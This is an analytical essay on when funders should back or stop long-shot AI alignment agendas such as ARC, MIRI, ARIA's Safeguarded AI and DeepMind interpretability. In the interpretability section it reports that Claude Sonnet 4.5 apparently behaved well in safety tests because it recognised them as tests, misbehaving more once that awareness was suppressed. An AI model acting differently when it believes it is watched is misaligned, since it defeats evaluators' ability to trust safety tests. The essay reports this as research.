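For guaranteed safe AI, the HACMS helicopter is the closest to a success, but its proofs covered only software, and a controller for a power grid also needs a model of the physical system. ARIA's researchers want AI to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to find but easy to check. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which works like the height of a ball in a bowl. If the height always falls, the ball must settle at the bottom. ARIA plans to move from cybersecurity to energy, transport and medical devices as its tools improve. The milestone gets a modest ratio because a team could meet it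 and still not know how to specify safety for a very capable AI.

An emulated fly needs a stricter test than walking. Researchers could fit the model to recordings of normal behaviour, use it to predict what happens when a group of neurons is silenced, and then silence the same neurons in live flies to check. A copy of the model with scrambled wiring should make clearly worse predictions. Eon Systems' virtual fly doesn't meet this standard.

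Tracing a social instinct would support Byrnes's account of the brain, though his explanation of compassion is still a sketch. But it wouldn't test the weakest condition of his agenda, that the same drives work in a machine that hasn't lived a human life. A more informative milestone would be an artificial agent that learns from a reward function based on those drives and still treats others well in situations unlike its training.

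### ARC's contest with sampling

ARC's goal of beating random sampling with mechanistic estimates is the clearest milestone of any theory-heavy agenda. Its researchers call an estimate mechanistic if it comes from a network's internal structure instead of from test runs. With sampling, halving the error takes four times as many runs.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) 2026 method tracks how averages and correlations change from one layer of a network to the next. ARC reports that for random networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run than sampling, because nobody had optimised the code for the hardware. In trained networks, more complicated patterns can dominate, and the method can't yet identify which ones to track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025)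 reports partial progress on a case between random and fully trained networks, a two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained.

The milestone needs careful wording. In earlier work on rare outputs that Hilton described, methods that use a model's internals had already beaten naive sampling, but some of the methods in that work weren't mechanistic, so they don't count here. The milestone should also cover many different questions about a network, because an explanation that only has to answer one question could just contain the answer.

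Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, has made forecasts that outsiders can check, which few agendas offer. In *Returning to ARC*, he puts the chance of reaching ARC's most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers redundant at about 10%. He adds that if the bet fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) public contest provided an early outside test. When ARC opened the contest, it wrote that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely. The prize pool has since grown to over $150,000, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The first main phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep.

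Methods that ran the network on carefully chosen inputs led that phase. One participant, jamesrahenry (2026), surveyed the published entries with help from a language model in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*. The best mechanistic method described there had about eight times the error of running the network on a good set of chosen inputs, although its error was 77% lower than that of an ARC-style method. One leading team reduced its error by about 18% by using a mechanistic calculation to correct its samples.

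This loss lowers the 10% estimate to 8% if the chance of losing was 70% assuming the agenda eventually succeeds, and 90% otherwise. A loss was likely even if the agenda eventually succeeds, because ARC had warned that its methods break down in deep networks. The loss doesn't refute the prediction, which was about the best *possible* algorithm, because a contest can only show the best one so far. The second phase, which closed on 17 October, used networks four times as wide and half as deep (AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026)). Those networks suit ARC's methods better, so a clear loss there would lower the estimate more.

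### The 2016 review of MIRI

Agent foundations has no such measure of progress, so funders have had to ask experts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review before deciding on a grant to MIRI.

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff because the funder wanted to know what an extra researcher would contribute. Four were about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet settled, and the fifth was about systems that reason about copies of themselves. Four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) divided up the papers so that two of them read each one. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student also wrote reviews.

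The fifth result was logical induction. MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. The advisers and staff then met for a day.

They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. More tentatively, they thought its agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other work they might fund. Reviewers found most of the papers nontrivial but unimpressive, and the advisers compared the total output to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, that judgement has held up well, since every leading AI system relies on deep learning.

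Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year, which MIRI (2016) described as its largest grant to date. The funder decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It thought any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year was defensible. It gave something because it might have misjudged the research, because few people worked on the problem full-time, and because MIRI had explained the problem early and helped other researchers get started. The grant also partly compensated MIRI for the staff time the review took.

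A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as before. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody comparable who was as excited about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so a large one no longer looked like such a strong endorsement. Its advisers' views still left it sceptical on balance, but it saw a much better case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

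For a long shot, one enthusiastic expert can reasonably outweigh several lukewarm ones. But a funder who keeps asking experts will eventually find an enthusiast. If each expert has a 5% chance of loving research that leads nowhere, there is a 40% chance that at least one of ten experts will love it. Both sides were partly right about logical induction. Theorists still use it, but it hasn't made any working AI system safer.

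### Why the experts disagreed

In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the reviewers mostly accepted that the mathematics was correct but disagreed about whether it mattered. An outside reviewer of the paper on self-reasoning systems guessed that only about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and wanted MIRI to continue it. One adviser rated it about as promising as other safety research. Another found it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but less promising than usual, because they didn't expect AI systems to reason mainly by proving theorems.

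Sometimes the same fact counted both for and against a paper. A reviewer complained that one algorithm's running time was doubly exponential, which is far too slow to use. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, replied in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016) that earlier ideal methods couldn't run on any computer at all, so he counted this as progress. He traced most of the wider disagreement to two questions that a more careful reading of the papers couldn't settle: how hard it is to align AI without a principled understanding of its reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

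Soares had also written down predictions before the reviews. He predicted a 20% chance that outside reviewers would call the paper with the slow algorithm good, a 60% chance of "meh" and a 20% chance of bad. MIRI expected a lukewarm response whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, the reviews were a poor milestone. For example, if a successful agenda had an 80% chance of a lukewarm response and a failing one had a 90% chance, getting that response would lower a 10% estimate of the agenda's success only to 9%.

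In comments that Soares included, Yudkowsky went further. He expected techniques that work in a real AI to have a simple core that takes three paragraphs to explain and that a reviewer would think they could have come up with themselves. He thought a difficult proof would more often be a sign that MIRI was still confused. He may be right about good theory, but bad theory can be simple too. If impressive and unimpressive papers are both compatible with success, an outsider needs some other sign of progress.

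### If funders pay only for visible results

A researcher whose funding depends on results within a year has a reason to choose problems that yield them. Choosing problems this way is known as streetlighting. The agent-checking team, for example, could switch from DNA to computer file permissions and pass every exam without modeling a protein. Outside surveys can strengthen this pressure. Arb Research tries to include early-stage work in its review but admits that the review mostly captures "legible work on legible problems". MIRI deliberately looked for questions that didn't fit existing fields, for which reviewers had no usual standard.

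Without visible results, outsiders can't tell whether researchers are gaining insight or drifting. Researchers who are getting nowhere may sincerely feel that they understand the problem better each year. Soares hoped that people would judge MIRI's intuitions more objectively as it built a record of solving problems or failing to. That is fair, but building such a record can take most of a decade.

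ARC's experience suggests that the conflict isn't always so sharp. Before 2025 it had no particular benchmark for its estimates. ARC says it found the details that made its 2026 algorithm accurate only because it had set a goal of beating sampling. But it had introduced the basic method in 2022, so it also needed some years of less measurable work first. A funder could give a new theory-heavy agenda two years to find a test that its critics accept, and treat finding the test as the first milestone.

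### Predictions, re-derivation and prizes

The easiest remedy is for researchers and critics to record predictions before a result arrives. Soares's forecasts were mostly about what reviewers would think. It would be more useful to predict which open problem a theory will solve, or how a network will behave. Critics should give their own probabilities, because a prediction that everyone expects to come true is no better a milestone than a promise to write a paper.

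Another option is to give a second team the problem without the solution. If it arrives at the same definition, the idea is less likely to reflect one group's taste. Something like this happened in ARC's contest, where several teams independently built the same arrangement of inputs and, within about a day of each other, two of them proved complementary theorems about why it works. Comparing their work also exposed a discrepancy, with one team measuring a 19% gain from completing the arrangement and another about 0.9%. AI makes re-derivation easier, but a model exposed to the original paper isn't an independent team. Two teams can also agree on a definition that is irrelevant to real AI systems.

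Prizes bring in outsiders, including ones who disagree with the agenda, and contestants in ARC's contest could use any method. But a prize requires a score, and some people will exploit it. ARC warned that contestants could cheat its counter of arithmetic operations, and a rescore at the end of the first main phase removed two top entries whose results no published technique could explain. A good prize for the agent-checking programme would reward anyone who gets a harmless stand-in for a dangerous sequence past the draft specification. Agent foundations usually has nothing to score, so its funders would have to rely on predictions and re-derivation.

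## Deciding when to stop

A milestone is useful only if missing it can change what the funder does. A team that misses one usually asks for more time, and sometimes the request is justified.

Hannun (2016), in *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, describes leading Foghorn, a project at Alphabet's moonshot company, X. Hannun expected giving up two years of work to be painful, but found it even harder to tell when a flaw was fatal, because a breakthrough might always be close. Rives (2022), in *Moonshot Compost*, recalls closing an X robotics project weeks before it would have reached its first customers. Rives thinks the team had known it was the wrong kind of project for X, but kept going out of optimism and loyalty to each other.

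Nobody can recover the years and money already spent, so these sunk costs shouldn't affect the decision. They affect it anyway, especially for a researcher whose reputation rests on one theory. Funders can make this worse. A team that expects to lose its grant for reporting bad news has a reason to find something encouraging to report. Astro Teller, who runs X, told Popular Science, in *Google [X]’s Astro Teller Sees The Future*, that most companies end up with "a huge number of un-killed projects".

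A funder also has good reason to hesitate before stopping a programme, because they can't easily restart it after ten specialists have left for other jobs. If they continue it this year, they can still stop it next year. Keeping that option open has some value, which the funder can estimate.

### When the next stage is worth paying for

A funder should keep funding a project as long as the expected gain from its next stage, including the value of what they would learn, exceeds the expected gain from the best other use of the people and money. Past spending should not affect the decision.

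Suppose the agent-checking team has milestones in years two and four, each with the same assumed chances as the earlier protein test (60% if the agenda will succeed, 20% if it will fail). Missing the first cuts the chance of technical success from 10% to about 5%, and missing the second cuts it to about 3%. By then the team has spent its grant, and it asks for another $10 million.

At 10%, the added chance of success was worth $56 million. At 3%, if nothing else has changed, it is worth about $15 million, or $13 million after counting by-products and harms, which is still more than the programme costs. But a funder with a rival proposal that would do $20 million of good with the same money should prefer the agent-checking programme only if its chance of success is above 4%. That funder should therefore continue after the first miss and stop after the second.

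A different threshold would change which programmes survive. The table assumes that the milestones are independent.

| Threshold | Stop after missing | Eventual successes ended | Eventual failures ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | The first milestone | 40% | 80% |
| 4% | The first two | 16% | 64% |
| 2% | The first three | 6% | 51% |

At the start, programmes that will fail outnumber those that will succeed by nine to one, so lowering the stopping threshold from 4% to 2% keeps about 12 failing programmes going for every successful one it saves.

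A mistake about the 60% can do more damage. Suppose good agendas are slower than the funder thinks, and have only a 30% chance of meeting each milestone. After two misses, the chance of success is then 8% instead of 3%, and the second grant is worth about $42 million. A funder who still assumed 60% would turn it down, and would end 49% of the programmes that were going to succeed. Slow successes are worth less if they come after the deadline, so this mistake matters most to someone who expects a late deadline.

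### What a test is worth

Instead of committing the whole $10 million after the second miss, the funder could pay $5 million for two more years and continue only if the team met another milestone. That would be better, but it would still do about $3.5 million less good than the rival proposal. The option to stop halfway lowers the threshold only from 3.9% to 3.7%, because finding out whether the team meets the milestone costs $5 million.

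A cheap test is much more valuable. Suppose an outside laboratory could check the weakest part of the protein model in six months for $500,000. The team would have an 80% chance of passing if the agenda will eventually succeed and a 5% chance if it will fail. Its overall chance of passing is only 7%, but a pass would raise the agenda's chance of success to 31% and make the second grant worth about $150 million more than the rival. Averaged over both results, the test is worth about $10 million. It would still be worth about $7 million if the team had a 20% chance of passing with an agenda that will fail.

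The chance of learning something is a good reason to run a cheap test, but a poor reason to pay two more years of salaries. If a cheap test of the weakest part of the project exists, the team should have run it at the beginning.

### Doing the hardest part first

X tries to tackle the hardest part of a project first. In *Tackle the Monkey First*, Teller (2016) imagines a team that has to teach a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. Some people would build the pedestal first to have something to show the boss, but the pedestal is useless if the monkey can't learn. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Astro Teller, Captain of Moonshots at X*, the company starts by asking why a project is most likely to fail.

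The hardest part of the agent-checking programme is building a model of protein binding with error limits that hold. The proof software is easier to build, especially now that AI can do some of the work. A team could spend two years on excellent proof software without learning whether the programme can work.

X's teams also agree on "kill metrics" before they start, while they have little money or emotion invested. Foghorn's metric was whether it could produce the equivalent of a gallon of petrol for $5 within five years. Petrol then cost about $8 a gallon in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia, and the team allowed $3 for distribution, marketing and profit. The team made the fuel, and spent half its effort estimating costs, with help from an engineer who had done this for oil refineries. When the cost model showed that the team could not reach $5, Hannun ended the project.

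Foghorn was easier to stop than an alignment agenda for two reasons. Its goal could be stated as a price, whereas a theory-heavy agenda may have no such number. Hannun could also expect other researchers to continue the work, since X published the results. According to Rives, some of the team later founded Ebb Carbon, a carbon-removal company.

### ARIA and the £18 million

ARIA's original 2024 thesis for Safeguarded AI had three parts. Several teams would build a language for world models and specifications, with a proof checker. One organisation would adapt frontier AI to write the models, find proofs and train controllers that met the specifications. Others would try out the resulting gatekeepers in areas such as power grids and clinical trials.

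The plan also depended on persuading governments. ARIA hoped to show that AI with guarantees could protect humanity from rogue AI within 15 years, while earning more than 5% of what unconstrained AI would earn. On ARIA's assumptions, it would then be rational for rival countries to agree to this route.

In April 2025, ARIA invited bids for the machine-learning part of its programme. It set aside £18 million for the winner and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. By November, David Dalrymple, the programme's director, thought he would probably choose none of them. Every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought ordinary AI development would do much of the work intended for the winner.

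Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that he hadn't considered abandoning the competition so close to the application deadline until the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools. In its new thesis, from May 2026, ARIA explained that it did this because AI was progressing rapidly. It also explained that it moved away from gatekeepers because international agreement had become less likely, and that it now aims to make society more resilient instead. ARIA dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems but let the existing ones finish. Nora Ammann, who had worked on the programme since before it began, replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became technical adviser. ARIA also acknowledged that it had been wrong to think developers might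 not make high-risk AI openly available.

ARIA stopped the machine-learning track because funding it would now add less to the chance of success. The track had barely started, so it hadn't missed a milestone. The same could happen to the agent-checking programme. If the grant's share of any success fell from 20% to 5% because others had taken up the work, the net value would drop from $44 million to $2 million, however well the team was doing.

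By cancelling the track, ARIA gave up a chance to show that a controller with proven safety limits could also outperform one without them, which would have been useful evidence about the alignment tax. A sceptic could ask why AI companies won't build the proof tools by default too. ARIA is counting on its free tools and those companies' models to improve each other. That is plausible, but ARIA should keep checking it, because the same assumption about AI progress has already led it to cancel one track.

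### MIRI's two decisions

MIRI stopped because its research was too slow. From 2017 it mainly tried to find new foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on the training methods behind today's models. MIRI kept most of this work private. The work was separate from agent foundations, which had been MIRI's focus from 2013.

At the end of 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left to make it their main work. Soares didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or the team had gone about it badly.

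MIRI had nothing ready to replace the project. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research and others moved to new experiments. The organisation spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan, supporting smaller research efforts and writing up its views. In 2023 it turned to policy and public communication because its leaders had become even less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected (MIRI, 2024). It now wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. It kept some alignment research, but at a lower priority.

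Savings made the change easier. In a later update, MIRI (2024) reported that it hadn't held a formal fundraiser since 2019 and expected to end the year with $16 million, enough for about two years. It didn't know how many of the people who had funded its research would also fund policy work. An organisation without reserves might have kept the old programme going because its funders liked it.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to support safety standards. One commenter argued that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, many with similar assumptions, so their lack of progress was weak evidence that the problem was out of reach. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change but wondered whether people hired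 for technical research would be good at policy.

The commenter is right that a few failures don't show that alignment is impossible, but MIRI only had to judge whether its own approach would work in time. The secrecy may have been a bigger loss. Outsiders can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is correct, so another team could repeat the same mistake. Foghorn's published results, by contrast, let others see why it failed.

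### Google DeepMind and full reverse-engineering

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal workings produce its behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team once hoped to reverse-engineer networks almost completely. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's internal activity into components people may recognise as concepts.

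A Google DeepMind team measured progress by how accurately the components reproduced the original activity. The scores improved, but nobody knew what score would be good enough. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, the team members admit that they learned little in the first six months about whether the approach would deliver what they had hoped for.

The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that detectors built from these components would work better on unfamiliar data, but that was mostly false. The tool was good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, but not good enough to justify the field's effort on it, so the team cut back.

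A result from Anthropic supported that decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When researchers partly suppressed this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. A simple adjustment derived from one pair of prompts worked best for suppressing it, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

During 2025 the team stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads it, had already told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The team now picks problems that matter for the safety of future AI and that it can test on current models. Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but they aim to see within two weeks whether an idea is working. After that they need a task that would show the insight is real. If they can't find one, they may extend the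 work once, for a fixed time.

In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. He thought much of the field had "given up" on understanding intelligence. Others replied that most progress comes from modest steps, which could greatly reduce the risk. A long-time sceptic of interpretability thought the outcome had been "entirely foreseeable".

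*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if researchers have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, only work that does so will survive, and that work may not explain the network. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that only ambitious interpretability might provide guarantees, for example that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs.

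The team accepts that some people should do open-ended research, though its members disagree about how much. Its best reply is that persisting with a great idea is easier than knowing which ideas are great. But two weeks would be far too short for most theory-heavy work, and the team allows more time where results take longer.

Other researchers have also kept the ambitious option open. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) argues that it is still viable, citing progress in finding simpler and more faithful explanations of what networks do. If Gao is right, Google DeepMind's team can return to the goal later. MIRI's decision was riskier in this respect, because few others were doing similar work.

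### Why ARIA was quickest

| | ARIA | MIRI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI advanced faster than expected | Research was too slow for the deadline | A favoured method did poorly on practical tasks |
| Speed | About a year of surprises, then a few conversations | Three years to stop, over two more to choose a new direction | About a year on the method, then a wider change during 2025 |
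| Kept | The tools and existing projects | Agent foundations and some rescue work | The team, its skills and some use of the method |
| Main loss | A test of AI controllers with proven limits | A rare kind of conceptual research | Effort towards full understanding |

ARIA had some advantages. Outside measurements of AI progress confirmed Dalrymple's impression, three or four people could make the decision, and another part of the programme could use the money. Of these advantages, MIRI had only the small group in charge. But a quick decision isn't necessarily a good one, and none of the three organisations' accounts mentions a stopping condition set in advance, so it is hard to say whether any of them stopped too early or too late.

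For the agent-checking programme, the funder and the team could agree on the following before the first payment:

- The team tests the protein model before it builds much proof software.
- The funder stops if the chance of success falls below 4%, using probabilities for each milestone that both sides wrote down at the start.
- Someone outside the programme decides whether the team has met a milestone.
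- The team can have one extension, of at most six months and $500,000, to run a named test.
- The funder reviews the grant early if AI companies begin doing the same work or the expected deadline moves by several years.
- The budget includes three months' pay after a decision to stop, so that the team can publish its data and explain what failed.

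## Testing the charge of comforting distraction

Some critics of long shots have a complaint that no stopping rule would answer. They say the work is a comforting distraction, which lets people feel they are doing something about AI while the danger grows. The complaint can mean four different things:

- Researchers choose assumptions that make their own work matter.
- Long shots take talented people away from work that would help sooner.
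- The promise of a technical fix weakens support for slowing or regulating AI.
- AI companies point to alignment research as an excuse to keep building.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a researcher might be honest about the odds while a company still uses the research as an excuse.

### Comfortable improbabilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known warning about convenient assumptions in April 2022. He described people who respond to an unpleasant fact about AI by saying that everyone is doomed if it is true, so they may as well assume it is false. He called this conditioning on a "comfortable improbability". He thought the argument could justify one such assumption at best, but that people keep adding more and lose count.

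Suppose an agenda's supporters assume that the deadline is late, that companies will adopt any method that works, and that language models will soon stop improving. If each assumption independently has a 20% chance of being true, there is a 0.8% chance that all three are true.

Hits-based funders do something similar when they back slow research that only helps if the deadline is late. But they multiply the payoff by the chance of a late deadline, whereas someone relying on a comfortable improbability leaves that chance out.

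Yudkowsky suggested judging work by how much it raises the log odds of survival, not giving up. On that scale, going from a 0.1% to a 0.2% chance counts about as much as going from 1% to 2%, although the second improvement adds ten times as much expected value. The scale may help people stay motivated when the odds are terrible, but it is a poor way to choose between grants.

*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a reply to Yudkowsky, borrows the idea of an "out" from the card game Magic: The Gathering. An out is a card that would let a losing player win, and a player who is far behind should plan around drawing one. The reply accepts that this approach could encourage people to rely on comforting but unlikely assumptions. It argues that people may still work on one unlikely part of a plan if any successful plan would probably need that part.

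Commenters objected that card players can count their outs, while nobody has a list of the ways to survive AI. One out might be that things are less bad than they look. If a player has a 5% chance of drawing the winning card but a 10% chance that the opponent is weaker than expected, staking everything on the card would be a mistake. Another commenter imagined 100 people pursuing their own outs and getting in each other's way. The reply's author admitted to knowing of no outs yet and was working on things that an out might require.

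That is a useful standard for research. Data on protein binding could help several approaches to biosecurity, so their value doesn't depend on one plan succeeding. Anyone valuing a theorem that matters only if future AI systems maximise a utility function needs an honest estimate of how likely that is.

It is harder to tell whether researchers are fooling themselves. Steven Byrnes's work on brain-like AGI is worth most if he is right that language models will level off. This alone is little evidence that he is fooling himself, because someone who expects brain-like AGI has a good reason to study it. He has also openly acknowledged the evidence against his guess, which counts in his favour. A funder should still use its own probability for brain-like AGI, because the people who choose to work on it are those who think it likely.

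### Who is taking talent from whom?

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner complained that almost nobody was working on the central problem of controlling AI more capable than people. He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers and perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning. Many of the 300, he wrote, were doing "blue-sky theory, pretty disconnected from actual ML models". He was especially doubtful about ARC's heuristic explanations, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments and crude tricks.

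Aschenbrenner was still glad the theoretical work existed. He also criticised the leading companies' main plan, which he thought amounted to improvising and hoping for the best. He wanted an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for COVID-19 vaccines, staffed by the best machine-learning researchers. Moving the theorists would do little to create such an effort. The six long shots with staffing estimates have 21 to 138 people, so transferring all of them would enlarge routine post-training by at most 28%.

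Headcounts could understate the loss if long shots attract a few exceptional people. But a gifted mathematician won't necessarily be a gifted engineer, and the formula for one grant already subtracts the value of the researcher's next-best job.

There are also signs that talent mostly moves the other way. In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Jan Kulveit said that in early 2023 his Prague research group, which studies systems made up of many agents, saw several easy ways to make language models more capable. The group didn't publish them and continued with theory, then had trouble keeping staff and raising money. Its funding has improved since 2026. Kulveit thinks that if the group had pursued the other ideas, it might have grown and its members might be richer and better known. Another commenter expected to earn about ten times as much in a job making AI more capable. Both have an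 interest in presenting theory as a sacrifice, but their accounts fit the staffing figures.

The complaint that ARC's research is detached from real models is also weaker now that ARC tests its methods on neural networks, although its clearest success is on random networks.

### Does a promised fix weaken support for regulation?

*AI Alignment as a Thought-Terminating Cliche* (2026) argues that the idea of alignment "lets you avoid any of the hard political or economic or moral questions". According to the essay, when someone asks what happens to democracy once the state no longer needs human labour, the usual answer is that an aligned AI would look after people's interests, so any bad outcome would show that the AI wasn't really aligned. The essay compares this to proposing to solve politics by finding the right dictator, an idea people would laugh at.

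In 2023, a commenter on Aschenbrenner's essay made the charge more directly, writing that alignment gives the public and politicians "a credible illusion of a path towards safety", which encourages companies to speed up. In the 2026 discussion of *What just happened?*, another commenter quoted the view that "The current bottleneck is political will, not research".

The essay has a good point about vague promises of aligned superintelligence, but it is much weaker against an agenda that defines success narrowly. For example, nobody could plausibly claim that a checker for DNA orders would protect democracy.

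Researchers can test whether hearing about a possible fix makes people less willing to accept costly policies, and climate researchers have studied a similar question. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, for example by spraying sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere. Critics worry about moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care. They argue that people who hear about geoengineering may lose interest in cutting emissions.

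Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, tested this on 2,284 Americans. One group read about solar geoengineering, another about ordinary ways to limit climate change, and a third about racism. Everyone also read about abortion and gene editing, to hide the study's purpose. Participants earned small sums by answering questions about the texts and could donate the money to climate charities. The researchers also measured clicks on climate petitions, support for a carbon tax and intentions to cut emissions. They found no significant effect of reading about geoengineering, and further tests gave evidence against an effect large enough to matter.

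*Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 2,509 Americans. Participants were randomly shown a balanced account of geoengineering, a message about cutting emissions, both or neither, and then asked about eight climate policies. The account of geoengineering had no significant effect on average support for the policies. On average, people who read it became more worried about global warming and less confident that technology could solve it without emissions cuts. Most of them took in the information, since about 70% could later identify the spraying method as one that some experts consider promising, compared with 20% of the others.

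The wording may matter, though. Antoan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a very optimistic account, suggesting that "we wouldn't have to do much more", reduced support for cutting emissions, while a more moderate account did not. A much larger test on Facebook, with about 340,000 people, also found little effect except with extreme messages.

Two studies used games in which players try to prevent a shared disaster. *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023) found that the threat of geoengineering could make players cooperate more. In *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game*, Andrews, Delton and Kline gave some players the role of policymaker. The ordinary players showed no moral hazard, but the policymakers expected it and were less willing to use geoengineering as a result.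 Fear of a distraction can therefore do harm even when the distraction doesn't happen.

That fear is easy to spread. Corner and Pidgeon (2014), in *Geoengineering, climate change scepticism and the ‘moral hazard’ argument*, showed British people an argument that geoengineering creates a moral hazard or an argument that it doesn't. Participants found the moral hazard argument more convincing overall.

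These findings may only partly carry over to AI. Reading about spraying sulphur into the sky may make climate change seem more serious because the idea is alarming. When AI companies say they are making AI safe, it sounds reassuring, so their statements may have more in common with the optimistic account that did reduce support. The experiments also measured how people reacted to a short text, whereas AI companies can spend years lobbying officials. And a few executives and politicians make the decisions that matter most for AI, and some of them may be looking for a reason not to act.

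The agent-checking programme's publicity could matter even if it changed the chance of an international agreement to slow AI by too little for any survey to detect. Suppose a funder values the agreement at $100 billion. The programme has an estimated net value of $44 million, so its publicity would cancel that value if it made the agreement 0.044 percentage points (about 1 in 2,300) less likely, and double it if it made the agreement more likely by the same amount.

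The experiments are some evidence that describing a long shot honestly does no harm, but they don't show that exaggerating its promise is harmless. The funder could require the team to say publicly that the checker will probably fail and wouldn't replace regulation. It could also copy the geoengineering design by giving people either a balanced or an optimistic account of alignment research and then asking their views on AI policy.

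### Research as an excuse to keep building

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment theorist John Wentworth describes how a company might choose a convenient safety strategy. He imagines a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI and meets two safety experts. One thinks alignment is incompatible with racing, while the other's views might allow it if interpreted loosely. Sam adopts the second expert's views, which become even more favourable to racing as they spread through the company. Wentworth says Sam might want the strategy as a "political fig leaf", or might be sincere but bad at noticing his own rationalisations.

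Richard Ngo thinks something like this happened. In *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers helped OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic push towards AGI "under the banner of safety". He attributes this to a culture he calls "pragmatic alignment", in which people accepted almost any argument that a piece of work would eventually reduce risk and rarely called out those who misused such arguments.

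Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to get higher ratings. Several alignment researchers presented this as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than people. Ngo says that the next step mostly never came, while the method helped turn language models into popular products. He also describes WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could search the internet. One argument for treating it as alignment work was that being able to look things up would make a model more honest. ChatGPT later reused much of WebGPT's code.

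People also defended rapid progress by saying it would prevent a sudden jump later. Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing for faster work on algorithms because computing power might otherwise build up unused. Ngo stopped trusting this argument when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power.

A former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, commenting on Ngo's essay, gave more direct evidence. Around 2018, the company advised researchers to dismiss questions about extinction as alarmism, and to say that DeepMind's AI would be "safe by design" and that it had experts working on this. Changing the policy took months of internal argument. The commenter blamed middle managers who didn't understand the risk, not the company's leaders. This is one person's memory, but it describes the kind of excuse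 that critics have in mind.

So the charge has some support, mostly when aimed at research inside AI companies. Ngo gives no example of a company defending itself by pointing to brain emulation or agent foundations. He is only "somewhat worried" that Paul Christiano's current research on explaining neural networks could have the same problem. A company also has little to gain from citing an outside project that will probably fail. ARIA's proof tools may be the most likely exception, because ARIA wants the leading companies to use them.

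### The comfort of work that shows results

Routine research offers more comfort than most long shots do, if comfort means a good salary, quick results and approval from colleagues. Wentworth thinks most of the field is streetlighting, like the drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

He gives two explanations. The first is selection. Alice spends a few months trying to get an AI to report what it knows. She understands how hard the problem is, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge, and produces small but tangible results. Funders keep supporting Bob, although nobody can measure whether his work will reduce the danger. The second is that people flinch from the hard part of a problem. Carol glimpses it, has no idea where to start and turns to an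 easier problem, which she can tell herself is a useful step.

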